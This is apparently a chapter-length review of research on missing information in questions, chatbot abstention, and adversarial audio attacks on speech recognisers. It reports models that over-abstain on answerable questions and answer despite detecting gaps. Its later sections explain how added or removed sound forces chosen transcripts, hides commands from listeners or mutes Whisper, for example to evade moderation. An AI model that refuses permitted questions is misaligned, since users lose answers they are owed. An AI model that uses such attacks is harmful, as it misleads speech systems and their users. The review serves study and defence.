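TextFooler deletes words to find the one that matters most to a classifier. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, went the other way and repeatedly removed the word that mattered least. They call this input reduction. A word's importance is

*g*(word) = *f*(answer | question) − *f*(answer | question without the word),

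where *f* is the probability that the model gives its original answer. The procedure estimates this for every word from the gradient, removes the word with the lowest value, and repeats for as long as the answer stays the same.

The table covers one question about a passage on the Super Bowl. According to the passage, the Panthers practised at San Jose State and the Broncos at Stanford University. The model marks where its answer starts and ends in the passage, with a confidence value for each.

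| Question | Confidence (start, end) | Removed next |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.90, 0.89 | Broncos |
| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.92, 0.88 | the |
| Where did practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.91, 0.88 | for |
| Where did practice the Super Bowl? | 0.92, 0.89 | Bowl |
| Where did practice the Super? | 0.94, 0.90 | the |
| Where did practice Super? | 0.93, 0.90 | Where |
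| did practice Super? | 0.40, 0.50 | |

The model answered "Stanford University" to every version of the question. The first deletion removed "Broncos", the word the model needed least, but a reader needs it because two teams practised in different places. The model's confidence fell sharply only when "Where" was deleted. It had apparently learned to look for a place mentioned near practising, with little regard for which team the question was about.

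A wider search for the shortest version cut SQuAD questions to 2.3 words on average. Feng and colleagues gave full questions to one group of people and reduced ones to another. On SQuAD, people's F1 score was 80.6 per cent with full questions and 31.7 per cent with reduced ones. On questions about photographs, their accuracy was 76.1 per cent with full questions and 40.6 per cent with reduced ones. When people had to choose between a reduced question and one of the same length with words deleted at random, they had almost no preference.

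The SQuAD model always had to mark some stretch of the passage, so it is fairer to criticize it for staying confident than for answering. Feng and colleagues attribute this to training, which never includes inputs that deserve low confidence. They fine-tuned their models to be unsure about reduced questions. The shortest versions of SQuAD questions that still produced the same answer then grew from an average of 2.3 words to 5.0, with no loss of accuracy. For questions about photographs, the average rose only from 2.3 to 2.9 words.

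### A different question with the same answer

No user types "did practice Super?", and it isn't obvious how a good model should respond to it. Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020) raised this objection in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension* and looked for over-stability, which they call undersensitivity, in natural questions.

In one passage, the Spanish attack Fort Caroline and rename it San Mateo. When asked what Fort Caroline became after the attack, BERT answered "San Mateo" with 98 per cent probability. When "Fort Caroline" in the question was replaced with "Robert Oppenheimer", BERT gave the same answer with 99 per cent probability. This is a commission perturbation in form, but it works by removing the name that tied the question to the passage.

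The attack swaps names in a question for others of the same type. It succeeds only if the model keeps its answer and gives it a higher probability than before. Welbl and colleagues trained BERT on SQuAD 2.0, which includes unanswerable questions and lets the model reply that there is no answer. With up to six swaps, and 256 candidates tried at each, the attack still succeeded on 54.7 per cent of the questions. The team read 100 of the successes and judged that 84 really did need a different answer or had none, which implies that the model truly failed on roughly 46 per cent of the questions. Swapping ordinary words instead of names succeeded up to 95 per cent of the time, but only 51 of the 100 examples the team read were valid.

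A further experiment suggests how models learn to ignore part of a question. If every training passage about quantities contains a single number, a model can answer "how many" by picking out the number. A BERT model trained on such passages had an F1 of 48.0 per cent when the test passages contained several numbers. A model trained and tested on the same mixture of passages reached 80.5. Adding swapped, unanswerable questions to the one-number training set raised the score from 48.0 to 58.9, presumably because the model had to use the rest of the question.

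The same remedy cut the success of the name-swapping attack from 54.7 to 18.9 per cent. BERT's overall F1 stayed at 76.5, but its F1 fell from 77.1 to 72.2 on answerable questions and rose from 76.0 to 80.7 on unanswerable ones. Part of the improvement may just come from BERT predicting more often that a question has no answer.

### Do chatbots ask for the missing fact?

A chatbot can say that something is missing instead of just marking a passage as its answer. *AbstentionBench* tests whether chatbots do this, using 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some lack a fact or don't make clear what the user wants. Others rest on a false premise, ask for an opinion, concern recent events, or have no known answer. Kirichenko and colleagues made some of the items by deleting everything before the final question in maths and science problems.

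The 20 models tested included GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Success ranged from nearly perfect on a set of questions that nobody can answer to nearly zero on MediQ, a medical diagnosis benchmark. Size hardly mattered, as Llama 3.1 did about as well with 8 billion weights as with 405 billion. Because a small language model judged the replies, and it agreed with human labels on 88 per cent of a sample, small differences between models mean little.

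Fan and colleagues made a subtler deletion, removing one number from each of 582 school arithmetic problems. People discarded any that were still solvable. The table shows how often models abstained and the average length of their replies in tokens.

| Model | Abstains: number missing | Abstains: complete | Length: number missing | Length: complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 44.0% | 0.5% | 219 | 246 |
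| GPT-4o | 46.9% | 0.5% | 202 | 212 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 55.7% | 0.3% | 838 | 348 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 23.7% | 1.4% | 1,516 | 384 |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) | 16.5% | 0.2% | 3,246 | 1,226 |
| s1.1-32B (reasoning) | 16.0% | 0.2% | 5,024 | 1,896 |

The models did far better when the gap was obvious. GPT-4o abstained 96 per cent of the time when Fan and colleagues attached a question to the wrong story, for example by ending a story about cookies with a question about pencils. It abstained 15 per cent of the time when a competition-level problem was missing one condition.

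### Does reasoning training make it worse?

Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and s1.1-32B are the most useful pair in the table, because s1.1 is the same Qwen model with extra training in step-by-step reasoning. After that training, its abstention rate fell from 44 per cent to 16. Kirichenko and colleagues compared this pair and a similar one built on Llama, and found that reasoning training reduced abstention by 24 per cent on average. Letting s1.1 reason for longer made its answers to complete questions more accurate, but its abstention stayed flat or got worse.

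Yet o1 has the highest abstention rate in the table, so reasoning doesn't always have this effect. The behaviour rewarded in training seems to matter more. In *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-8B only on complete problems and rewarded only correct answers. Its accuracy on school arithmetic rose from 83.7 to 93.9 per cent, but its score for handling missing premises fell from 22.8 to 8.7. When they made about 30 per cent of the problems incomplete and rewarded suitable replies to those, the missing-premise score reached 51.7 and arithmetic accuracy was 91.5 per cent. The test used the same scheme as the reward, which favours their method, but that doesn't explain the fall under answer-only training.

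Fine-tuning can also easily pass bad habits from one model to another. After Fan and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on just 50 of DeepSeek R1's replies to unsolvable formulas, it was less likely to decline to answer when given incomplete arithmetic problems, and it wrote longer replies.

Many of these models express doubt and then answer anyway. In its reasoning, DeepSeek R1 questioned whether the problem was solvable for 95.5 per cent of the incomplete problems, usually by about the second step, but it abstained on only 16.5 per cent. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise concludes that reasoning models internally recognise whether a problem is solvable but fail to express it. However, I would not assume that every such doubt means the model noticed the missing information.

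Reasoning models routinely express doubt in their reasoning text. When Kirichenko and colleagues counted those doubts as abstentions, more of the abstentions were on questions that had an answer.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, measured how often models detected that a question was incomplete and, separately, how often they declined to answer it. The models abstained on only 18.6 to 41.4 per cent of incomplete questions. Training one of them, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, to abstain raised its rate from 21.1 to 63.6 per cent. The trained model detected the missing information in 77.8 per cent of cases, so it answered about 14 per cent of the questions despite detecting the problem and failed to detect it in another 22 per cent. Making the model decide whether a question was answerable before trying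 to solve it brought abstention after detection close to 100 per cent, but a different remedy is needed when the model doesn't detect the gap.

People handle questions with missing information well, at least when they know that some have no answer. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) showed volunteers examples of answerable and unanswerable questions and analysed the replies of 83 of them. The volunteers identified unanswerable questions well above chance and spent no longer on them than on answerable ones. The reasoning models were also warned that information might be missing, but every one abstained less reliably than the people did.

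### Scoring a model that asks

A test made up only of incomplete questions would give full marks to a chatbot that replies "Could you tell me more?" to everything. Testers therefore need complete questions too, and two measures:

abstention recall = incomplete questions on which the model abstains ÷ all incomplete questions

abstention precision = incomplete questions on which the model abstains ÷ all questions on which it abstains.

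The table gives invented counts for 100 incomplete and 100 complete questions.

| Model | Abstains: incomplete | Abstains: complete | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 0 | 0 | 0% | undefined |
| Always asks back | 100 | 100 | 100% | 50% |
| Rarely asks | 47 | 1 | 47% | 98% |
| Asks selectively | 80 | 10 | 80% | 89% |

Researchers often combine precision and recall into an F1 score, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). The model that always asks back answers nothing, yet it scores 67 per cent, ahead of the 64 per cent for the model that rarely asks. A fair test also has to count correct answers to the complete questions, where the model that always asks back scores zero.

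Precision also depends on the mix of questions. If only 100 of 1,000 questions were incomplete, the selective model would abstain on 80 of them and on 90 complete ones, and its precision would drop from 89 to 47 per cent. It would still abstain on 10 per cent of complete questions, so that figure is easier to apply to real use. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) uses a version of *AbstentionBench* in which 44.7 per cent of the prompts are unanswerable, probably far more than in most conversations.

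Some models abstain too often. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), which tests answers based on supplied documents, found that Claude Sonnet 4 abstained correctly in every case where the documents contradicted each other. But it also abstained on 26 per cent of the questions it should have answered, compared with 6.5 per cent for GPT-5.

The newest models differ widely in how readily they abstain. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight of them on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, asking each question once with the correct option and once with a wrong option in its place. With the correct option present, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol abstained 0.2 per cent of the time, the Claude models 36 to 49 per cent, and ChatGPT Astra 63 per cent. Removing the correct option raised Astra's rate by only 11 points, the largest rise of any model. Astra therefore abstained on about 74 per cent of the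 questions with no correct option (its recall), but only about 54 per cent of its abstentions were on such questions (its precision), barely more than if it had abstained at random. Some models may have abstained because they didn't know the answer, which is reasonable in a specialised subject. Even so, a high abstention rate by itself is poor evidence that a model can tell when the answer is missing.

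### When is it better to assume?

Nearly every request leaves something out, and an assistant that asked about all of it would be exhausting to use. Tsvilodub and colleagues accept this, and say that models should abstain only in critical cases. The case for filling gaps is strongest when one reading is much the likeliest and a mistake is cheap to fix. As a rough rule, asking is worthwhile if

*q* × *h* > *c*,

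where *q* is the chance that the assumption is wrong, *h* the harm if it is, and *c* the cost of one more question. If French is right for four Brussels colleagues in five and a new translation takes a minute, assuming French costs 12 seconds on average. Reading and answering a question would take about as long, so the chatbot may as well translate. For Bella, almost any guess at the weight is wrong and the harm could be serious.

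Stating the assumption lowers *h*, because the user can catch the mistake. Benchmarks disagree about how to score this. Under Fan and colleagues' definition, a model that names the missing number, assumes a value and gives an answer has failed. Kirichenko and colleagues count caveats as abstention, so the same reply could pass. Tong and colleagues reward five kinds of reply as follows:

| Reply to a missing premise | Reward |
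|---|---|
| Asks for the missing fact | 1.0 |
| Gives a formula with the fact left open | 0.6 |
| Declines to answer | 0.3 |
| States an assumption and answers | −0.3 |
| Invents the fact silently | −1.0 |

Ranking a refusal above a stated assumption makes sense for arithmetic, where there is no reason to prefer one invented number to another, but it would be a bad rule for the email. Formulas should be used more often, because "5 mg for each kilogram she weighs" gives Bella's owner most of what they need without inventing anything.

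The evidence favours asking for a missing fact when the answer depends heavily on it and the user couldn't easily spot a wrong guess. Medical questions often meet both conditions because, as Gu and colleagues point out, people leave out symptoms, test results or other medicines and still want a specific recommendation. Asking helps only if the chatbot combines the reply with the earlier messages, which is itself difficult.

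Developers can easily change what a model does by default when its reference material leaves something out. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), two models received material that covered only part of a question. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71 per cent of the uncovered parts, and the small open model Llama 3.1 8B did so for about 90 per cent. Adding one sentence that told them to stay within the material cut these rates to 0 and 6 per cent. The true rates are probably higher, because the remaining errors are hard for the automatic judge to detect. With the added sentence, Llama also withheld answers to 7 per cent of the parts that the material did cover.

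This kind of instruction teaches a model to decline to answer, which is easier than asking a good question. In Tong and colleagues' training runs, refusals appeared early, while formulas and requests for the missing fact increased more slowly. *Abstain-R1* (2026) also found that larger models and stronger reasoners do not reliably explain what is missing after they decline, and that training them specifically to do so helps.

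## How can added sound make a system mishear?

Added sound can change how a system transcribes a user's speech, so a chatbot can give a wrong answer even when the user has stated every fact it needs. *Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems for Mission-Critical Applications* (Huynh, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a patient who asks for medical help while an attacker adds noise that makes the system transcribe the request as a statement that all is well.

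### From waveform to text

A recording typically reaches a speech recogniser as 16,000 numbers a second. DeepSpeech, an open-source recogniser that several early attacks targeted, divides the recording into 50 frames a second and measures how the energy in each frame is spread across frequencies. A neural network then gives each frame a probability for every letter, for a space, and for a "blank", which adds nothing to the text.

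People hold sounds for different lengths of time, so many sequences of frames can spell the same text. To get the text from a sequence, the recogniser merges repeated letters and then deletes the blanks. If "–" is the blank, the six frames "n n o – o n" become "noon". Without the blank, the two o's would merge into one. The probability of a phrase is the sum over every sequence that reduces to it:

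Pr(phrase) = Σ Pr(sequence), where Pr(sequence) is the product of its frame probabilities.

With three frames, for example, five sequences spell "no": "nno", "noo", "–no", "n–o" and "no–". The network's loss is −log Pr(phrase), and an attacker can alter the recording to lower the loss for any phrase they choose.

### Forcing a chosen transcript

Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, adapted their attack on images to do this. For a recording *x* and a chosen text *t*, they solved

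minimise size(*d*)² + *c* × loss(*x* + *d*, *t*), with the loudness of *d* at most *m*.

As with images, the first term keeps the change small, while the second now makes the chosen text likely. Each time the search succeeded, they lowered the limit *m* and continued until they could find no quieter solution. They measured loudness in decibels, relative to the speech:

relative loudness = 20 × log₁₀(peak of *d* ÷ peak of *x*).

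Carlini and Wagner took 100 recordings, chose ten wrong texts for each, and added sound that made DeepSpeech produce exactly the chosen text every time. They measured the peak of the added sound in decibels relative to the peak of the speech. A more negative number means a quieter addition, and every 20 decibels is a factor of ten. The average was −31 decibels, or about a thirty-fifth of the speech's peak, which they compare to the difference between the background noise in a quiet room and a person talking. But 95 per cent of cases fell anywhere between −45 and −15 decibels, and at −15 the added peak is nearly a fifth of the speech's. They report no listening test to show whether people would notice the added sound.

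The same method made DeepSpeech transcribe speech from classical music, with added sound averaging −20 decibels. Making it transcribe nothing was much easier and took added sound of less than −45 decibels. Carlini and Wagner think this partly explains why longer recordings were easier to attack, since the attacker can silence the sounds that don't fit the chosen text instead of having to create new ones, as they must with a short recording.

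The fast gradient sign method, which works on images in a single step, could make a transcript wrong but could not make the system produce a transcript chosen by the attacker. The loss fell at first and then levelled off, because a speech recogniser's response to sound is too nonlinear for a single step in one direction. The theory that adversarial examples arise because models are nearly linear therefore fits speech recognition less well than it fits images.

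The 100 per cent success rate applies to an attacker who has the model's weights, can spend about an hour of computing on each recording, and can give the recogniser the file directly.

### Hiding the change from human hearing

Peak loudness only roughly predicts what people notice, because a hiss that a loud vowel covers may be obvious in a pause. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018) used a model of hearing. A loud sound makes people less sensitive to quieter ones at nearby frequencies, an effect called masking. MP3 compression saves space by discarding detail that masking hides, and Schönherr and colleagues used the same hearing thresholds to decide where they could add sound.

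One attack targeted Kaldi, a recogniser in which a network estimates the speech sounds in each frame and a separate search finds the most likely words. The attack first matches the sounds of the attacker's chosen text to the parts of the recording that suit them best. It then adjusts the recording step by step, making smaller changes where a listener would be more likely to hear them. In one example, Kaldi transcribed an altered recording of a sentence about the cost of a Disney project as "I am a space invader coming for you".

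The table shows how strictly the thresholds could be applied to speech after 500 steps. The word error rate compares Kaldi's output with the *attacker's* text, so a low rate means a successful attack.

| Allowance above the hearing threshold | Word error rate against the attacker's text | Average audible excess |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2.1% | 10.1 dB |
| 40 dB | 11.1% | 6.5 dB |
| 20 dB | 36.4% | 5.5 dB |
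| 0 dB | 138.2% | 3.1 dB |

Attacks that were better hidden gave less control over the transcript. In the bottom row, the rate exceeds 100 per cent because Kaldi can still transcribe words from the original speech, which count as insertions. Even there, some of the added sound remained above the threshold, partly because a change at one frequency also affects neighbouring frequencies.

The paper's headline success rate of up to 98 per cent comes from a separate test, which allowed up to 5,000 steps and required the exact text. With an allowance of 40 decibels, the attack worked on 98 of 100 speech recordings. With no allowance, the attack is slow, but it still worked on 91 of 100 music recordings.

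Schönherr and colleagues also ran two listening tests, both with headphones in a soundproofed room. In the first, 22 people typed out what they heard. Their word error rate was 12.59 per cent on the original recordings and 12.61 per cent on the attacked ones, and nobody made out a hidden command. In the second, 30 people rated the sound quality of different versions of nine clips, and the researchers kept the ratings of 27. Applying the hearing thresholds clearly improved the ratings, but listeners still usually preferred the original. The one exception was a clip of birdsong, for which they often rated the two about equally.

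People couldn't understand the hidden command, but they could often hear a difference when they compared the altered recording with the original. A victim would not normally have the original, as Schönherr and colleagues point out, and might mistake any remaining noise for a poor recording.

### One sound for many recordings

Both of these attacks compute a new sound for each recording, which takes too long for live speech. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*, Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2019) looked for a single sound that would spoil the transcript of almost any recording. They went through 5,000 recordings in turn. If DeepSpeech still transcribed one reasonably well with the current sound added, they computed the smallest change to the sound that would spoil the transcript, made that change, and cut back anything above the loudness limit.

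The result was about nine seconds long. An attack counted as successful if

character error rate = characters substituted, deleted or inserted ÷ length of the original transcript

was above 0.5. On recordings that they had not used to build the sound, it succeeded 56 per cent of the time at −42 decibels and 89 per cent at −32. Random noise of the same peak loudness did far less damage, as with images. The sound also transferred to a recogniser of a different design, based on WaveNet, with a success rate of 42 per cent at −32 decibels and 63 per cent at −30.

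The attack is untargeted, so its goal is easier than Carlini and Wagner's. At −32 decibels, the average character error rate was 1.11. The rate can exceed 1 only if the new transcript is longer than the old one, so the attack made DeepSpeech add text at least sometimes. Neekhara and colleagues call the sound "quasi-imperceptible" but, like Carlini and Wagner, report no listening test.

### Muting Whisper

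Added sound can also make a recogniser transcribe nothing. Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, attacked Whisper, a family of recognisers from OpenAI whose weights anyone can download. Whisper generates a transcript one token at a time and stops when it produces a token that marks the end. The team computed a 0.64-second sound that, when placed before the speech, makes this end marker the most likely first token, so Whisper stops before transcribing any words.

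Researchers computed a separate sound for each of eight Whisper speech-recognition models and tested it on unseen audiobook recordings. With the sound added, the models produced empty transcripts for 97.8 to 99.7 per cent of the recordings, which normally gave transcripts of about 18 words. A random sound of the same length had no effect. The computed sounds also worked on more than 92 per cent of recordings from talks, television broadcasts and volunteers.

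In the terms used here, this attack is a commission perturbation that causes an error of omission. The attack did not fully mute a few recordings, but the medium-sized model's transcripts of these still shrank from an average of 43 words to 25, and nearly all the errors were deletions. A shortened transcript may be more dangerous for a chatbot than an empty one, because it is harder to notice.

A sound built to mute one Whisper model is unlikely to mute another unless the attacker designs it for both. Sounds built to mute transcription also worked unevenly when the models translated speech into English. The smallest model still produced no text for at least 94 per cent of recordings in each of the four languages tested, but the medium-sized one did so for only 11 per cent of French recordings and 51 per cent of German ones. Raina and colleagues did not test the largest Whisper models.

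They suggest that someone could use the sound to get hate speech past automatic moderation, or to stop others from transcribing a private conversation.

### What a loudspeaker and a room change

An attack computed on an audio file is designed for a recogniser that receives the file's exact sample values. Playing the file through a loudspeaker changes those values, because the speaker and microphone alter the sound and the room adds echoes and background noise. Carlini and Wagner's examples stopped working when played aloud. Adding random noise too weak to disturb the transcription of ordinary speech also made them fail.

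An attacker can allow for such changes by searching for a sound that works under many random distortions, but the sound has to be louder. Carlini and Wagner needed about 10 more decibels to withstand random noise and 15 more to withstand MP3 compression, multiplying the peak of the added sound by about three and six respectively. Schönherr and colleagues, who also tested only audio files, suggest that a lift would suit an attacker because its echoes could be calculated in advance and nobody would be suspicious of music there.

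Other kinds of attack already worked through the air in 2018. Carlini and Wagner mention commands disguised as noise and commands sent as ultrasound, which people can't hear but a microphone can pick up. Raina and colleagues cite later work on physical attacks against commercial speech devices, such as *Devil's Whisper* (2020). The failure of the 2018 examples is therefore no evidence that today's assistants are safe.

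The room also makes no difference when the attacker supplies the recording, as with a voicemail or an uploaded video. The file may still be compressed on the way. Direct input is a realistic assumption in these cases, but much less so for a voice assistant in a kitchen.

### Chat-Audio Attacks

An audio-language model has to reply to speech as well as recognise it. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Who Can Withstand Chat-Audio Attacks?*, tested how altered sound affects the replies. They took 360 short lines, mostly from television series, and had a synthetic voice read them clearly. They then altered the recordings in four ways:

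- **Content:** the voice reads a slightly reworded line, for example with a synonym.
- **Emotion:** the voice uses the opposite emotional tone, or music of the opposite mood plays behind it.
- **Explicit noise:** wind, car horns, chatter or similar sounds play in the background.
- **Implicit noise:** a tone too low (15 Hz) or too high (22,000 Hz) for people to hear accompanies the speech.

The benchmark has 1,680 recordings, 360 of them unaltered. Its "attacks" are closer to a stress test, because nobody computed the changes to mislead a particular model.

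Yang and colleagues compared the wording of each model's replies to the altered recordings with that of its replies to the unaltered ones. They also had GPT-4o rate the replies and asked five students to rate how well each reply answered the original line. The table gives the students' average ratings, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best).

| Model | Unaltered | Content | Emotion | Explicit noise | Implicit noise |
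|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechGPT | 2.52 | 2.12 | 1.78 | 1.43 | 1.66 |
| SALMONN | 2.04 | 2.03 | 2.25 | 1.98 | 1.55 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 3.82 | 3.02 | 2.88 | 2.34 | 2.77 |
| Llama-Omni | 3.75 | 3.40 | 3.22 | 2.88 | 3.15 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.92 | 3.20 | 3.41 | 3.24 | 2.87 |
| GPT-4o | 4.33 | 3.88 | 4.12 | 3.27 | 3.08 |

GPT-4o gave the best replies in most conditions, and Yang and colleagues conclude that it is the most resilient. But it also started from the highest rating, and inaudible tones lowered that rating by 1.25 points, more than any other model's. Llama-Omni did slightly better than GPT-4o on those recordings.

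Comparing wording is a poor way to measure robustness. GPT-4o's replies to altered recordings shared little wording with its replies to the originals. SALMONN's shared much more, yet the students rated GPT-4o's replies far higher. A chatbot can answer the same remark in many good ways, so a fair test would also measure how much its replies vary when it receives the same recording twice.

The inaudible tones may work partly because of how software handles sound. A system that works with 16,000 samples a second, as DeepSpeech does, can represent frequencies only up to 8,000 Hz. If it converts a recording to that rate without first filtering out higher frequencies, a tone at 22,000 Hz reappears at 6,000 Hz, where it overlaps with speech. The model would then receive a loud whistle that no person in the room could hear. Yang and colleagues made these tones loud, but they did not establish why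 the replies got worse.

A good model may be right to change its answer when the emotion changes. Angry words in a cheerful voice may be sarcastic, and Yang and colleagues argue that a model that ignores the mismatch is missing something, which would make it over-stable. *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (2026) points out that a system that transcribes speech before replying can't detect the mismatch, because the transcript discards the tone of voice.

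### Is it safer to transcribe first?

Yang and colleagues attribute SpeechGPT's poor results to this design, since noise that damages the transcript also affects every later step. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) reports the opposite for systems that use Whisper. When several background voices together were as loud as the speech, one Whisper-based system lost 2.6 percentage points of accuracy at judging whether a sentence was positive or negative, while Gemini, which took the sound directly, lost 10.2. Gemini went from 2.0 points ahead in clean sound to 5.6 behind in the noise.

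The quality of the recogniser probably explains the disagreement better than the design does. Whisper's developers trained it on 680,000 hours of varied recordings, which helps it cope with ordinary noise but did not protect it against Raina and colleagues' 0.64-second sound. A developer who tests a recogniser in a noisy café therefore learns little about how well it will withstand an attacker.

### When the sound has nothing to do with the question

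Sound can also affect a model's answer to a typed question. In *When Silence Matters*, Li, Lin and Lee (2025) gave six open audio-language models written questions that needed no audio, and attached five seconds of silence, five seconds of faint noise, or a real sound such as rain or an animal call. Accuracy usually fell, but only slightly. For example, Phi-4-Multimodal's accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 78.8 per cent to between 74.4 and 76.3 per cent.

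A small change in accuracy can hide many changed answers. To count these, the researchers measured

influence rate = (answers that went from wrong to right + answers that went from right to wrong) ÷ all questions.

The small model Qwen2.5-Omni-3B scored 79.15 per cent on school arithmetic both without audio and with silence attached. Yet its influence rate was 10.2 per cent, so about 5 per cent of its answers became wrong and another 5 per cent became right. For Phi-4-Multimodal on the science questions, the influence rate was about 16 per cent with each kind of sound.

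These models usually chose the most likely token at each step, so random sampling can't explain the changes. But any addition to a prompt might change a borderline answer. Comparing the effect of sound with that of a few meaningless typed words would show whether sound is especially disruptive. Part of the effect seems to come from having any audio at all. When Li and colleagues replaced silence with noise, 5.7 per cent of Qwen's arithmetic answers switched between right and wrong, about half as many as when they added silence to a question that had no audio. Longer silences and louder noise did more harm.

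Telling the models to focus on the useful input made no consistent difference. Taking the most common of eight answers cut the influence rate for Qwen with silence from 10.2 to 4.3 per cent, but the model had to generate eight times as many answers.

Silence can therefore affect a system's answer. A tester who replaces a recording with silence to see how much the sound contributes should also ask the question with no audio attached.

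### Voice assistants in 2026

Recent tests of commercial voice systems use everyday sounds, so they show how the systems perform in normal conditions, not what a determined attacker could do. In *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), simulated customers telephoned voice agents from OpenAI, Google and xAI with 278 tasks, such as returning a purchase or changing a flight. The agents completed 31 to 51 per cent of the tasks with clean sound, and 26 to 38 per cent with background noise, varied accents and interruptions. GPT-5 completed 85 per cent of the same tasks in text.

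Adding only noise and a poor phone line lowered the average success rate on the 114 shopping tasks from 55 to 51 per cent, while accents alone lowered it to 44. The drop from noise was only two to five tasks per agent, which could be chance, although all three agents did worse. The accents came from synthetic voices, so Ray and colleagues treat that result as indicative only.

The agents also had trouble deciding which sounds to answer. OpenAI's agent ignored only 6 per cent of coughs, murmurs of agreement and remarks meant for someone else, compared with 54 per cent for Google's and 57 per cent for xAI's. But OpenAI's agent responded whenever it should have, while Google's did not respond to nearly a third of the customer's turns.

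Many calls failed at the start because the agent could not get the customer's name or email address right, even when the customer spelled it out. A misheard letter in a name or email address is as hard to detect as a mistyped digit in a number.

A good assistant would at least admit when it had not heard something. *MSI-Bench* (2026) tested this with 96 recordings in which a background voice gave the necessary information while someone else spoke in the foreground. When the background voice was 8 decibels louder than the foreground voice, Gemini 3.1 Pro recovered the information in 62.5 per cent of cases, while three people averaged 98.5 per cent. When it was 8 decibels quieter, the model and the people both recovered only about 16 per cent.

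Gemini flagged 44 per cent of its misses when the voice was easiest to hear, but only 6 per cent when it was nearly impossible to hear. Its unsupported answers rose from about 20 of 96 cases to about 76 of 96. GPT Realtime 2.1 flagged 42 to 56 per cent of its misses however loud the competing voice was.

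## What happens when part of the speech is missing?

Speech often reaches a chatbot with gaps in it. A phone network drops packets of sound, an app starts recording after the user has begun to talk, or a hesitant speaker leaves long stretches without words. All of these happen without an attacker, and most experiments on missing speech don't involve one. The main exception is an attack that removes only sounds that listeners hardly need.

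### Removing the weak parts of the sound

Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues (2019), in *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"*, designed their attack for a dissident who wants a phone call to stay clear to a friend but to defeat a government's automatic transcription. The attack is black-box and untargeted. The title comes from a recogniser that transcribed an altered recording of "no evil" as "Kenansville", a town in Florida. The attack works as follows:

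1. It splits the recording into components. One version uses the Fourier transform, which describes *N* samples *x*₀ to *x*ₙ₋₁ as a sum of steady waves. The strength of wave *k* is |*f*ₖ|, where *f*ₖ = Σ *x*ₙ exp(−2π*ikn*/*N*), summed over all the samples.
2. It sets every component weaker than a threshold to zero.
3. It rebuilds the sound from the remaining components and sends it to the recogniser.
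4. If the transcript is still right, it raises the threshold. If the transcript is wrong, it lowers the threshold to restore some of the sound. It then tries again, up to 15 times in all.

Each try halves the range of possible thresholds, so 15 tries are enough to find one among 32,768 (2¹⁵). According to Abdullah and colleagues, earlier black-box attacks on speech needed hundreds of thousands of queries. A second version of the attack splits the recording into patterns computed from that recording.

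The team tried both versions on two Google recognisers, Facebook's Wit, and the open-source systems DeepSpeech and CMU Sphinx, using recordings of 1,000 common English words. Every recogniser got at least 85 per cent of the words wrong before the distortion reached the average that a 2G phone connection adds. Google's model for phone calls withstood more distortion than its ordinary one, probably because Google had trained it on noisy calls.

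The distortion limit is only a rough guide to what people can understand, so the team also ran a listening test. They telephoned 61 people, played each a conversation of about a minute with some parts altered, and asked for a transcript. Accuracy was 98 per cent on the unaltered parts and 90 per cent on the altered ones. The team reports no significant difference, because the *p*-value of 0.024 was above the threshold of 0.01 they had chosen in advance. That doesn't show that the altered parts were as clear as the unaltered ones, and the drop would be significant under the more common threshold of 0.05. People understood most of the altered speech, which is all a dissident needs, but the attack probably makes it harder to follow.

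The team also estimates that recordings built to fool Google's phone model would fool each of the other four recognisers 42 to 87 per cent of the time. They inferred this from how much distortion each recogniser could withstand, rather than by playing the recordings to it.

### How one damaged sound spoils a sentence

Abdullah and colleagues also damaged one phoneme, a single speech sound such as a vowel, in each copy of a sentence. They discarded half of the components in a 31-millisecond window, the average length of a phoneme, and left the rest unchanged. When they damaged one sound in the word "greasy", Wit transcribed an eleven-word sentence as "nope". They compared the words in the transcripts from before and after the attack, using a score where 1 means the same words. The average score was 0.36 for Wit, 0.40 and 0.70 for two versions of DeepSpeech, and 0.78 for Google's ordinary model.

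The team's explanation is that recognisers use the words they have already transcribed to interpret the next ones, so one error spoils the words after it. But their measure covers the whole sentence, and the damage sometimes affected earlier words. When they altered a vowel in "choreographer" in the sentence "then the choreographer must arbitrate", Google's model returned "Democrat ographer must arbitrate", with the words before the vowel wrong and the last two right. With the Fourier version of the attack, damaging a vowel was more likely to spoil its own word than damaging any other type of sound. The harm to the rest of the sentence was about the same for every type of sound.

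A packet of phone audio typically holds about 20 milliseconds of speech, so losing one leaves a gap of about that length. But networks lose packets more or less at random, and phone software tries to fill the gaps, so these figures don't predict how much harm a bad line does. Abdullah and colleagues sent attacked recordings over a real mobile network, and the Fourier version survived transmission better than the other. All these recognisers date from 2019 or earlier, before Whisper.

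### Invented text in the pauses

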